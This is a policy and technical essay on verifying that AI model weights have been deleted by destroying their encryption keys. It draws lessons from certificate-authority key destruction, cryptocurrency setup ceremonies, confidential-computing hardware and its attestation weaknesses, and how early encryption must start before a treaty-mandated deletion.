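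Under all four, a CA could wait until its root expires or is removed from the root stores, then stop the audits and keep the private key in a safe indefinitely. Destroying the key is at most one of several ways to end the audit requirement. Google can order an extra audit when a CA destroys a key, but its policy doesn't automatically require one.

Mozilla considered a 2020 draft by Wilson that would have let audits end early once the CA had destroyed every copy of the key, "as evidenced by a Qualified Auditor's key destruction report". Ryan Sleevi, who then worked on Chrome's root store, said in the same discussion that some CAs had asked for removal on a Monday and expected to be free of the rules by Tuesday, while browsers still trusted their roots. Under the draft, a CA's obligations would have lasted until removal was complete, but a CA that was going out of business and couldn't wait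 could have destroyed its key instead.

Tim Hollebeek of the CA DigiCert doubted that destroying a key should release anyone from audits. Destroying a root key doesn't stop the intermediate keys beneath it from issuing certificates, and the CA may have intermediates it never disclosed. He added that a CA might be closing because people doubted its records. Sleevi pointed out that browsers might also still depend on the CA's servers to learn which certificates it had revoked (Wilson, 2021, *Synopsis of Proposed Changes to MRSP v. 2.7.1*). Wilson agreed to work on this point, and the current policy has no such clause.

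Hollebeek's objection applies almost unchanged to model weights, with data keys in place of intermediate keys. An auditor who had seen only the destruction of the wrapping key would not know whether somebody had already unwrapped and kept any data keys.

Jakob Bohm, another participant in the 2020 discussion, described how a CA could avoid keeping a root key in custody for years. It could create the key in front of auditors, sign five intermediate certificates, sign revocation notices in advance for various emergencies, and destroy the key before anyone left the room. One day of evidence would then cover the key's whole life, whereas Mozilla and Google trust a root for up to 15 years. Bohm pointed out the drawback that the CA could never sign anything else with the key, even if new rules required it. Wilson hoped that no CA would destroy a root key while it might still need to revoke an intermediate.

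### Gaps and missing records

Wilson (2024) warned in *MRSP 3.0* that an auditor's report on a key's creation is "likely useless" if the CA later leaves the key unprotected. When a CA employee asked about a gap between audits, Wilson replied that Mozilla might consider a good excuse, but would treat the key as compromised if the gap was unjustified or part of a security lapse. A CA asking for leniency would have to explain publicly why the gap occurred and how it had protected the key. It would also need an independent auditor to confirm afterward that the protections had stayed in place.

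This is a sensible presumption, and a treaty could copy it, but the consequences would be harsher because a developer, unlike a CA, can't repair the damage with a new key. If a developer can't account for its wrapping key during one month in the third year, every checkpoint saved by then remains permanently in doubt. The parties would therefore need to agree beforehand on how long an interruption can last and what evidence could excuse it, so that a fault such as a broken camera doesn't lead to a diplomatic dispute.

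Even certificate authorities (CAs) have incomplete records. The CA/Browser Forum's *Audit Lifecycle* lists the main events in a root's life, from preparing the facility to destroying the key, because unclear rules had led CAs to miss some of the right audits. Mozilla expects that CAs may be unable to produce a ceremony report for root certificates created before July 2012, so it estimates the age of those keys from the start date on the certificate. That estimate is good enough for deciding when to retire an old signing key, but it can't show whether anyone copied the key on the day it was made.

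### What an auditor's opinion on destruction covers

Outsiders can read less about a key's destruction than about its generation. Google requires applicants to post public links to their key generation reports. None of the four sets of rules clearly requires a CA to publish a destruction report, so the only public evidence of destruction may be a line in the next annual audit statement.

Many auditors of certificate authorities (CAs) follow WebTrust, which is set out in CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019). Their opinions concern controls, meaning the procedures and equipment that a CA uses to keep its keys safe. *Adequacy of Security policies and implementation*, from India's regulator, the CCA, says in typical wording that a CA should have controls that give "reasonable assurance that CA keys are completely destroyed".

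A clean opinion in those terms means only that the CA had suitable procedures and appears to have followed them, and that the auditor found no significant exception. For a particular ceremony, the auditor can add that named people erased the listed devices and backups. The auditor does not certify that no other copy exists. Such a copy would have to be found through custody records, most of which the CA keeps itself.

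Those records are more useful when an auditor has to disclose what is missing from the audit. Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements* asks auditors to list each facility and state whether they visited it in person. The list includes any place that stores an encrypted, deactivated copy of a CA's private key, so it should cover the backup vault as well as the main data center. A WebTrust auditor who cannot examine a site cannot give a clean opinion. In milder cases the auditor gives a qualified opinion that names the exception, and in worse ones reports that the controls aren't working or declines to give an opinion.

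Allowing inspectors to report that they could not reach a conclusion would be valuable in a treaty, because inspectors under political pressure may find this easier than accusing a government of hiding a key. The treaty would have to specify what follows an inconclusive result, since a developer that preferred one to a bad result could keep inspectors out of one building.

The usual reports give browser makers only limited visibility into a CA's controls and the auditor's tests, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, CAs that serve websites will need a second, more detailed report covering what the auditor tested, how, and with what result. These reports can stay confidential, but the CA must give Mozilla its latest one within 30 days of a request. Having both a public and a confidential report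 would also suit model weights, since a developer could give a rival's inspectors security details that it wouldn't want to publish.

Browser makers once pressed for witnessed key destruction, in a case where they couldn't rely on revocation. In July 2020, Sleevi warned that many CAs had put the wrong permission in their intermediate certificates, which let the holder of an intermediate key sign statements about whether other certificates from the same parent were still valid. If the parent revoked the intermediate, the holder could sign a statement that the intermediate was still valid, and some software would accept it. Sleevi argued that the CAs should destroy the keys as well as revoke the certificates, and that witnessed destruction reports were probably justified. Several CAs destroyed keys as a result, while others asked for more time because customers depended on the certificates.

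This is the closest the industry has come to the problem of model weights. A signing key normally becomes harmless once browsers stop trusting it, but these keys could have remained dangerous, as a key to encrypted weights would. The CAs still had little reason to keep them, because they could issue replacement intermediate certificates without the faulty permission. Actually destroying the old keys took some work and annoyed customers, but the CAs lost no lasting capability.

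### Trustico's copies

In February 2018, the British certificate reseller Trustico asked DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates. DigiCert, which had recently taken over the business that issued them, wanted evidence that the keys were compromised. Trustico's chief executive replied with an email containing the private keys for about 23,000 of the certificates. Sending the keys compromised them, so DigiCert had to revoke those certificates within 24 hours.

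Customers had created the keys with a tool on Trustico's website, and the company had kept copies in what it called cold storage. If a customer had later erased its key from its own server in front of witnesses, both the customer and the witnesses would have wrongly believed that the key was gone, because Trustico had kept a copy since the key was created. This is why the design has an HSM create the wrapping key and has witnesses present from the start.

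Trustico disclosed the archived keys voluntarily because it wanted the certificates revoked. No outside audit or search had found the archive. A developer with a hidden copy of a weight key would have no similar reason to disclose it.

The CA/Browser Forum's current rules prohibit other parties from archiving a customer's private key without the customer's authorization, and bar CAs from generating keys for customers' websites. These rules help assign blame, but they can't prevent a website that generates a key for a customer from secretly keeping a copy, and the customer has no way to check.

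### Ceremonies that discard a secret

Some cryptocurrencies are secure only if a secret used to set them up is destroyed. Zcash lets people make payments without revealing the sender, the recipient or the amount. Each of these payments includes a short mathematical proof that the sender had the money and didn't spend it twice. Zcash's original proof system needed public parameters computed from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs and create coins from nothing, so developers called the numbers "toxic waste".

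In October 2016, six people in different places generated the first parameters together. Each contributed secret values using a computer that had never been connected to a network, and moved data on and off it with DVDs. They then destroyed the computers. The developer Peter Todd, who had done his part while driving across British Columbia, burned his with a propane torch. One participant used a false name and turned out in 2022 to be Edward Snowden. Someone could forge a proof only if all six had kept or leaked their secrets.

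Later ceremonies were much larger. The 2016 method required a fixed group to stay available through several rounds. Powers of Tau, a ceremony for the next version of Zcash, let people contribute one after another and leave, and 87 took part between late 2017 and early 2018. Two of them generated randomness from radioactive Chernobyl graphite while flying in a small plane. A second stage with about 90 participants completed the parameters.

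Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ran the largest such ceremony in 2023. It needed parameters for KZG commitments, short values that let someone prove facts about a large body of data without sending all of it. Anyone could contribute from a web browser, and by August the ceremony had collected 141,416 contributions. The number of contributors was probably lower, since someone with several accounts could contribute several times.

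### Why one honest participant is enough

Powers of Tau and the KZG ceremony both produce a list of points on an elliptic curve:

*G*, *τG*, *τ*²*G*, *τ*³*G*, …

*G* is a public starting point, and *τG* means *G* added to itself *τ* times. Computing *τG* from *τ* is easy, but there is no known practical way to work out *τ* from *τG* on the curves used here. People can use the list without knowing *τ*.

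The first participant picks a secret *s*₁ and publishes the list for *τ* = *s*₁. The second picks *s*₂ and multiplies the points by *s*₂, *s*₂², *s*₂³ and so on, which turns the list into the one for *τ* = *s*₁*s*₂. This doesn't require knowing *s*₁. After *n* participants,

*τ* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

Each participant also publishes a proof that the new list correctly updates the previous one, so nobody can discard the earlier contributions and start again with their own *τ*. Each participant then erases their secret.

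Suppose three people pick 3, 5 and 4, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The product is 60, so *τ* is 9. If the first and third people conspire, they know that their secrets multiply to 12, so *τ* is the remainder of 12 × *s*₂. That remainder takes each value from 1 to 16 exactly once as *s*₂ runs from 1 to 16, so without the second person's number, every value of *τ* is still possible. In a real ceremony the numbers have about 77 digits, so the conspirators can't try them all against the published list.

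Needing only one honest participant is a much weaker requirement than the DNSSEC root's, where the outsiders are a safeguard only if most of them are honest. If each of Zcash's first six participants had an independent 10 percent chance of being dishonest or hacked, the chance that all six were was one in a million. If 99.9 percent of the contributions to Ethereum's ceremony had been bad, about 141 good ones would have remained. A skeptic could also take part and erase their own secret, and would then not need to trust any other participant.

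Once the group is reasonably large, the participants' independence matters more than their number. If there is a 1 percent chance that everyone's software has the same flaw, that risk stays at 1 percent whether 87 people take part or 141,416. Ethereum reduced this risk by accepting contributions from several independently written programs. All participants also relied on the same mathematics, so someone might recover *τ* from the published points, for example with a large quantum computer, even if no participant had cheated.

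The first Zcash ceremony failed for a reason unrelated to its participants. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found an error in the paper on which the parameters were based. The ceremony had published extra values that should have stayed secret, and anyone with them could forge proofs without the toxic waste. The company took the ceremony's transcript offline, replaced the system that October, and disclosed the problem in February 2019. It found no sign that anyone had counterfeited coins.

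Six people had apparently destroyed their secrets as planned, but that wasn't enough. A deletion scheme could fail in the same way if, for example, its software wrote data keys to an error log. The model would then still be recoverable, even if the developer was honest and every witness did their job perfectly.

Zcash's software provides a partial check by tracking how many coins enter and leave the private part of the system. Large-scale counterfeiting could eventually show up as more coins leaving than had entered. If someone kept a key to model weights, there would be no such imbalance for outsiders to notice.

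### Why a weight key is different

The design already gives part of this guarantee to each party that contributes to the wrapping key, because nobody can regenerate the key without every input. But the HSM still holds the complete key, and erasing an input leaves that copy intact. The cryptocurrency ceremonies had no equivalent device, and *τ* never existed in one place unless every participant cheated.

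They could manage without it because afterward people need only the public list, not *τ*, so each participant can erase their secret within hours or even minutes. A weight key, however, is needed every time a machine loads the model, so if one party destroyed its share on the first day, the developer would lose the model that day.

The parties could come closer by never assembling the wrapping key. Suppose three of them hold secret numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and the wrapping key is a private key equal to their sum, *x*. To unwrap a data key, a machine sends each party a point *R* that was stored with the wrapped key. The parties return *x*₁*R*, *x*₂*R* and *x*₃*R*, and the machine adds these to get *xR*, which it uses to unlock the data key. Nobody learns *x*. To carry out the deletion, any one party can erase its number, and the other two can't unwrap anything again.

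This gives the wrapping key the same protection as *τ*. It relies on elliptic curves, which the late-2026 findings have made less attractive, although a lattice-based version may be possible. Any party could also shut the model down early. A more basic problem is that each successful request puts a complete data key, and then the weights, on a machine. A single copy of either would defeat the deletion, even if the three parties behave honestly afterward.

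The probabilities therefore work in opposite directions. In a setup ceremony, every participant has to fail, so each new one makes failure less likely. With a weight key, a single bad release is enough, so each new release makes failure more likely. Suppose a developer loads a model 10 times a day for two years, or 7,300 times, and each time there is an independent one-in-100,000 chance that somebody keeps the data key. The chance of at least one surviving copy is

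1 − 0.99999⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 7 percent

Reducing the number of releases or making each one harder to exploit would change that figure, but adding a hundred more honest shareholders would not.

In principle, the parties could also run the model jointly, with each holding a share of the weights that is meaningless on its own. Cryptographic protocols for this exist, but they are far slower than ordinary computation, and a developer would probably not accept them for a model with a trillion weights. The model would also have to be trained this way, since otherwise a complete copy would have existed before the weights were split.

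In 2022 Zcash adopted a proof system that needs no secret setup, so new parameters no longer require a ceremony. Encryption can't do without a secret, because the secret is what lets some people read a file that others can't.

The one-honest-participant guarantee best suits the archived checkpoints discussed earlier, whose data keys the training system encrypts with a public key. The three parties could each hold a share of the private key, without ever assembling it, instead of keeping the key in a safe. As long as nobody had asked to open the archive, any one party could later delete that stored copy by erasing its share, which is a single number.

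## Where weights and keys are exposed in AI systems today

An archived checkpoint can stay encrypted for years, but machines must decrypt the weights to train or run a large model because computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow. Each of these machines needs a data key to load the weights and holds them in plaintext. The number of machines and who owns them change over the model's life.

### One model from training to a partner's data center

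One copy of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 14 TB during training. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 183 GB of usable memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, so that copy would need at least 77 chips. A large training cluster has thousands of chips, which together hold many plaintext copies of the weights.

To save a checkpoint, each server copies its part of the model from the chips into its own ordinary memory (host memory), encrypts it there and sends it to storage. During this process, host memory contains both the plaintext and the data key. The keys return to host memory whenever training restarts. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 chips in roughly 2,000 servers and was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. Under this design, each server would have needed a data key at every restart.

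Evaluation exposes the weights less, since most evaluators only send the model questions, but researchers who study a model's internal workings need machines that hold its weights. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, exposes both the old weights and the new ones. So does compression, because a program has to read the original weights in plaintext to write the smaller version.

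Serving exposes the weights most widely and for longest. *CloakLM* points out that during training, the weights keep changing and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. During serving, identical copies sit in chip memory for long periods, often in rented data centers where the developer controls the software but a cloud company owns the servers and the links between them.

The cloud company's site also needs a way to unwrap data keys. It can send them to the developer's HSMs each time, or use its own HSMs with a copy of the wrapping key. The second option is more reliable for customers, but it gives the witnesses more devices to inventory, and those devices may be in a building owned by a company outside the agreement.

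| Stage | Plaintext weights | Plaintext data keys |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Memory of every AI chip in the cluster | Host memory at each start and restart |
| Saving a checkpoint | Host memory, until encryption finishes | Host memory during the save |
| Evaluation | Machines that run the model | Host memory at each load |
| Fine-tuning and compression | Chip and host memory, plus any temporary files | Host memory, for the old model and the new one |
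| Serving | Chip memory, for as long as the service runs | Host memory at each load |
| Transfer to a cloud partner | None on the way, if the developer sends ciphertext | The partner's host memory at each load |

The table assumes that the developer follows the design, but actual practice has been looser. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected them to confine weights to data centers over time. An unencrypted copy on one of those laptops would still be readable after every key was destroyed.

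### Why encryption at rest is not enough

Cloud storage services routinely encrypt whatever they store, a practice known as encryption at rest. This protects the data if someone steals a drive. But the service decrypts a file for any user with permission to read it, so an engineer who downloads a checkpoint gets plaintext. A developer could truthfully say that its stored weights had always been encrypted at rest and still have plaintext copies throughout the company. Crypto-shredding requires that files leave storage as ciphertext and that only an approved program can decrypt them.

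Encryption at rest does not protect data in memory. An administrator can usually read the memory of any program on a server. Operating systems also sometimes write memory to disk, for example by saving a crashed program's memory so that engineers can find the fault. If the program was loading a model when it crashed, the file could contain both the weights and the data key. This feature is easy to turn off, but witnesses would have to confirm that it was off on every machine.

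Confidential computing reduces this exposure. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the host memory of a protected virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 and later chips can encrypt traffic between the GPU and the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs. Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips, such as the B200, encrypt those links.

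Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* and the Blackwell benchmark both describe the memory as encrypted, while *CloakLM* states that the chip only controls who can read it and that the weights are stored there in plaintext. The benchmark measured speed without testing the security features, so it doesn't settle the question, and a cautious witness should assume the weights are in plaintext.

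### What confidential mode costs

*CloakLM* reports that most models in service run without confidential computing, and attributes this to a delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent. Newer measurements suggest the overhead can be much lower, but it depends heavily on the software.

The Blackwell benchmark ran the same work on the same server with confidential mode on and off. Well-tuned software lost 1 to 3 percent of its throughput when serving models. Unmodified software lost 34 to 39 percent on a single chip, mostly because the chip sat idle until each small encrypted transfer finished. Moving those transfers to a background process removed nearly all of the loss. Training on eight chips took about 10 to 13 percent longer because the traffic between chips was encrypted, and software changes can't recover that time.

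Confidential mode slows older chips more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent requests at a fixed rate to two models on one H100. Confidential mode was 15.0 percent slower than ordinary mode for one model and 17.5 percent slower for the other. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it calculates them relative to the slower, confidential run. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models in and out of an H100's memory and found throughput 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode.

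| Work | Hardware | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, tuned software | One to eight B200s | About 1–3% of throughput |
| Serving, unmodified software | One B200 | 34–39% of throughput |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% more time |
| Serving at a fixed request rate | One H100 | 15–18% of throughput |
| Serving with frequent model swaps | One H100 | 31–41% of throughput |

All of these tests used a single server. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-parameter model needs at least eleven B200s just to hold its weights, and servers usually have eight. Training it takes many more. In confidential mode, Nvidia blocks the usual direct route between chips in different servers, so data has to pass through both servers' CPUs. The benchmark didn't measure the slowdown from this, and its training tests used models with only about 40 billion parameters, so the 10 to 13 percent figure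 is probably a lower bound for a frontier training run. For serving a compressed model that fits on one server, a slowdown of a few percent is realistic.

### Which hardware guarantees have failed

Confidential computing was built to protect a cloud customer from the cloud company's software and staff, but it still relies on whoever hosts the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, states that the design trusts the host not to attack the chip physically. In a deletion agreement, the host may be the developer, the party under suspicion.

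Independent tests have found several guarantees that fail:

- With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, forged attestations for recent Intel server processors and passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU work without protection, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update.
- The same researchers extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, also with physical access, which AMD considers outside what the product is meant to withstand.
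- On AMD's older EPYC Milan processors, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that someone who controls the host's software can forge attestations for any firmware version without opening the machine; AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware since 2021 blocks the first stage of the attack, but doesn't address the second.
- On fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors, the software that manages virtual machines could corrupt protected memory, according to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, and AMD has released firmware to fix this.
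- Researchers with physical access found a possible way to run their own code on the security processor inside several EPYC generations, for which AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware mitigations.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the first finding concerns its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and that Intel considers such physical attacks outside its products' scope. That position is defensible for a company selling to cloud customers, because cloud companies guard the machines, but it is a serious problem for verifying that model weights have been deleted.

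The forged attestations matter most for deletion. A developer that could forge one would get a data key from the HSM, and the log would record an ordinary release to an approved machine, so witnesses reading it years later would find nothing wrong.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from particular processors in known, secure locations. Because a robust hardware fix isn't realistic for now, Sakurai (2026) proposes a way to do this in *TEE Anchor*. The organization that manages a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and anyone checking an attestation also checks the certificate. The extra check adds about five milliseconds. But the scheme assumes that the organization guards its machines honestly. If that organization is the AI developer, the certificate only confirms that the machine is held by the party whose deletion is being verified.

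A treaty could adapt Sakurai's scheme by also requiring the rival's signature, which the rival would give only for processors in rooms that both sides guard. This adaptation is an inference from the scheme. It would replace trust in the chip with trust in cameras, seals and guards, which inspectors understand better, but a large service might need such rooms in dozens of data centers.

Outsiders also can't examine much of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), which tries to reconstruct how Nvidia's confidential computing works, notes that Nvidia has published some components but that most remain closed, either inside the chip or as programs without source code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that insecure AI chips may have to be replaced before governments can rely on their built-in features. For existing chips, it suggests using separate monitoring devices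 that both sides have vetted instead.

### What developers and cloud companies say they do

Most published advice on weight security aims to prevent theft. The standard reference is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels, the fifth of which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. The report describes 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. SecurityWeek reported at the time that hardware able to run encrypted weights without letting the plaintext out might take five years to develop.

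In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It advised organizations to isolate stored weights, for instance in a restricted zone or with a hardware security module (HSM), and to plan for irretrievable deletion of models and cryptographic keys. The guidance was for organizations protecting their own systems and didn't recommend that they prove a deletion to anyone else.

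Developers have since adopted some of these ideas. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorize access to the weights of its most capable models and had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The next month it published a confidential inference design with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), in which weights stay encrypted until an attested environment receives the key. Microsoft said in late 2024 that it would put its own HSM chip in every new data center server from 2025. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a published design doesn't mean that every copy of a model runs that way.

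*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how weights might be secured in the future. The draft, written with advice from engineers at leading developers, is intended to make the fifth security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each within a single building and disconnected from outside networks, where only signed programs could run. Each AI chip would store keys in a dedicated area that the server can't read, and would decrypt weights only inside the chip. Training, fine-tuning, serving and research on the model's internals would all take place within the enclaves.

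Moving a model from one enclave to another would require encrypted physical media, so every copy in transit would be ciphertext, which would suit crypto-shredding very well. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips fall short. On Blackwell, for example, the GPU's memory protection depends on the CPU's protected area, and commercial designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

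Their draft also calls for hardware that caps outgoing data, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. A cap of about 63 kilobytes per second would make 2 TB take a year to send. At four bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), that allows about 16,000 tokens of output per second. In the Blackwell benchmark, the fastest confidential run on all eight of a server's chips produced about 5,700 tokens per second, so the cap would accommodate roughly three such servers. Compressing the text would help somewhat. This might be enough for a model that a developer uses only for its own research, but not for a public service with millions of users. The cap would do almost nothing to protect a 32-byte key.

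Tools for keeping weights encrypted outside the chip are now on sale and reasonably fast, and developers have begun to limit outgoing data. Protection against an owner with physical access has hardly improved since 2024. The published measures defend the developer against outsiders and disloyal employees, but none would stop the company's leadership from approving an extra copy.

### The chance that no data key ever leaked

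Even an honest developer can leak data keys by accident. In the earlier example, 7,300 releases carried about a 7 percent chance of leaving a copy behind. In general, if each release leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none of *m* releases leaks is

(1 − *p*)^*m*

For *p* = 10⁻⁵ and *m* = 10⁵, the chance of no leak is about 37 percent, and the expected number of leaks is one. A training run like Meta's would reach 100,000 key releases in under a week if every server received the key at every restart.

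| Releases | No leak if *p* = 10⁻⁵ | No leak if *p* = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 90.5% |

Nobody has measured *p*, so these values are only illustrations. The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every release, though a busy research cluster is probably riskier than a locked-down serving machine. Having one server fetch the key and pass it to the others wouldn't help much, because *m* should count every machine that receives the key. Keeping a model loaded for longer helps, and operators already have a reason to do this in confidential mode because it makes loading slow.

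Independence is the most important assumption, and the least realistic one. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the approved program has a bug that leaks the key every time, and otherwise it never leaks. Any particular release then has a 1 percent chance of leaking, but the chance of no leak after 100,000 releases is still 99 percent. With independent leaks at the same rate, it would be practically zero. If *q* is the chance of such a bug, a better estimate is

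(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*m*

If *q* is 5 percent, the chance of no leak cannot exceed 95 percent, however small *p* and *m* are. At that point, inspecting the program helps more than eliminating more releases.

The rate of accidental copying can't be used to estimate the chance of deliberate copying, which depends on whether the owner wants a copy and whether any machine can be exploited to make one. An owner that wants to keep the key will pick the release that is easiest to exploit, on the machine with the weakest monitoring, rather than wait for a one-in-100,000 accident, and it needs to succeed only once. A rival that puts the chance of successful deliberate copying at 20 percent can't be more than 80 percent confident in the deletion, however small *p* is.

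### Models that survive the key

Some versions of a model would survive key destruction even if no key had ever leaked. In the simplest case, the developer has published the weights, so anyone may have a plaintext copy, which works without a key.

Fine-tuned versions are easier to overlook. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a full fine-tuned model stored under another wrapping key preserves nearly everything the original could do. A developer could exploit this by training the model for a few more steps, renaming the result and saving it under a key the agreement doesn't mention. The agreement would have to cover every model derived from the forbidden one, and the witnesses' inventory would have to include the keys to all of them.

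Many fine-tuned versions consist only of a small file of changes, called an adapter. A common method represents the changes to a large table of weights as the product of two thin ones. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000, which has 100 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 needs only 2 × 10,000 × 16 = 320,000. The adapter is useless without the original weights, so it can safely survive the deletion. But if *W* is the original, Δ the change and *W′* the full fine-tuned model, then

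*W* = *W′* − Δ

Anyone who has both *W′* and the adapter can therefore recover the original, apart from rounding error. This matters when customers hold their own keys. Amazon Bedrock, for example, lets customers encrypt their customized models with keys they manage. If one of those encrypted files contained a full model, the customer's key would have to be destroyed too.

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, so it doesn't need the first model's weights. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. A student is usually weaker than the original but can be good enough to matter, and it has its own weights and keys. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect partly for this reason. A developer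 that kept a large archive of outputs could even train a student after the key-destruction ceremony.

Finally, the people who built the model still know how they did it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that such knowledge, unlike weights, generally can't be isolated as a single digital object, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. There is no key whose destruction would erase this knowledge, and a developer with the same staff, data and chips could train a similar model again.

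## How early encryption must start for later deletion to be verifiable

Destroying every key would not remove a plaintext copy saved before encryption began, which is why NIST wants data encrypted before it is stored. A later deletion can therefore prove less if encryption starts late or if the encryption rule leaves out any machine or company.

### Five starting points

Suppose a developer trains a model in early 2027 and releases it in July. In 2028, the developer's government signs an agreement that requires the model to be deleted in 2029.

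If the developer starts encrypting only after its government signs, the weights will already have spent a year unencrypted on training machines, researchers' computers and cloud partners' servers. Witnesses can watch the whole process after the signing, and their evidence about 2028 and 2029 may be excellent, but it won't cover those earlier copies. In the earlier example of hourly checkpoints, the training run alone would have filled 1,260 drives with plaintext, so inspectors would again have to search for drives.

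Encrypting the weights after training but before release is better than waiting until after release, because the copies sent to other companies are then ciphertext. The plaintext copies have stayed in the developer's own buildings, where fewer people could have misplaced one. This helps much less if the developer is the suspect, because it had sole access to the training cluster and could have kept a plaintext copy.

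A developer could also encrypt from the first checkpoint but keep the keys and records to itself. If it does this honestly and carefully, destroying the keys deletes the model. That might satisfy its own management and government, but a rival would have only the developer's word that the model was deleted.

A better option is to keep records that auditors can examine later, including the HSMs' attestations for each key, the log of data-key releases and the measurements of the software that received those keys. To show that it didn't write the 2027 log in 2029, the developer can publish a hash of the log every day, which takes less than 12 kilobytes a year. An auditor can then confirm that the log hasn't changed since, though not that it was true or complete when the developer wrote it. An attestation forged with the TEE.fail method, for example, would look the same in the log as a genuine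 one.

Outside witnesses can be present from the first checkpoint. They contribute randomness to the wrapping key, count the devices that hold it, and watch those devices until the key is destroyed.

| Encryption starts | What key destruction in 2029 would show | What a rival must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| After the government signs, with witnesses | Encrypted copies made since 2028 are unreadable | Nobody kept plaintext from training, testing or the first year of service |
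| After training but before release, with witnesses | Encrypted copies sent to servers and cloud partners are unreadable | Nobody kept plaintext from the training period |
| First checkpoint, developer alone | Every stored copy is unreadable, if the developer's account is true | The entire account, including how many keys existed |
| First checkpoint, auditable records | The same, with records that the developer hasn't rewritten | The records were complete and the devices behaved as they attested |
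| First checkpoint, outside witnesses | No key remains in any device or share the witnesses counted | Nobody took plaintext or a data key from a machine that ran the model |

The risk in the last row also applies to every other row. Apart from that risk, the most valuable improvement depends on what the rival is worried about. For forgotten backups, most of the gain comes from encrypting at the first checkpoint, and witnesses add little. For a copy the developer kept on purpose, nearly all the gain comes from the witnesses.

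Existing commitments mostly lead to the developer-only version. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, lists encryption of stored weights and an internal register of their locations among its security measures for unreleased models. Like the draft SL5 standard and Anthropic's published controls, described earlier, these measures aim to stop theft. None of these would by itself give a rival government a record of the keys.

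In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests a rule that would come closer to auditable records. During and after training, developers would give an independent body a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash, to every checkpoint and its training data. The body would learn nothing about the weights, but witnesses at a deletion ceremony could check the decrypted model against a hash submitted years earlier. The rule is one of several examples of what the United States and China might agree to, and it doesn't cover keys.

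### How late is too late

If an agreement caps training compute, encryption can start after the first checkpoint but must start by the time the run crosses the cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, for example, anyone may train a model with less compute than that, so a surviving plaintext copy of a checkpoint from before the crossing breaks no rule. At a steady rate of computation, a run of *R* FLOP crosses a cap of *K* after a fraction *K*/*R* of the run.

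A 90-day run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cross a cap of 10^24 on day 18, after 432 hourly checkpoints. A run of the same length using 10^26 FLOP would cross it in less than 22 hours. The developer also can't know in 2027 what cap governments will choose in 2028. Since encrypting a few more days of checkpoints takes almost no extra work, it makes sense to start encrypting at the beginning of the run.

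The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the harm from starting encryption late. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency cited earlier, halving the computation is equivalent to going back about seven and a half months. A plaintext checkpoint from halfway through a run would therefore be worth about as much as a finished model from seven and a half months before. That is close to the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes, so keeping the checkpoint could defeat the purpose of the deletion. Someone with the checkpoint would also have to repeat the later fine-tuning, but this usually takes much less computation than the main run.

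### Models that already exist

Deletion would be hardest to verify for today's frontier models. Their developers may have encrypted some or all of the stored copies, but no outside group is known to have watched the keys from the start. If a government demanded deletion in 2027, witnesses could at best certify what happened to copies encrypted after they arrived. Even that certification would have no value for models with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1.

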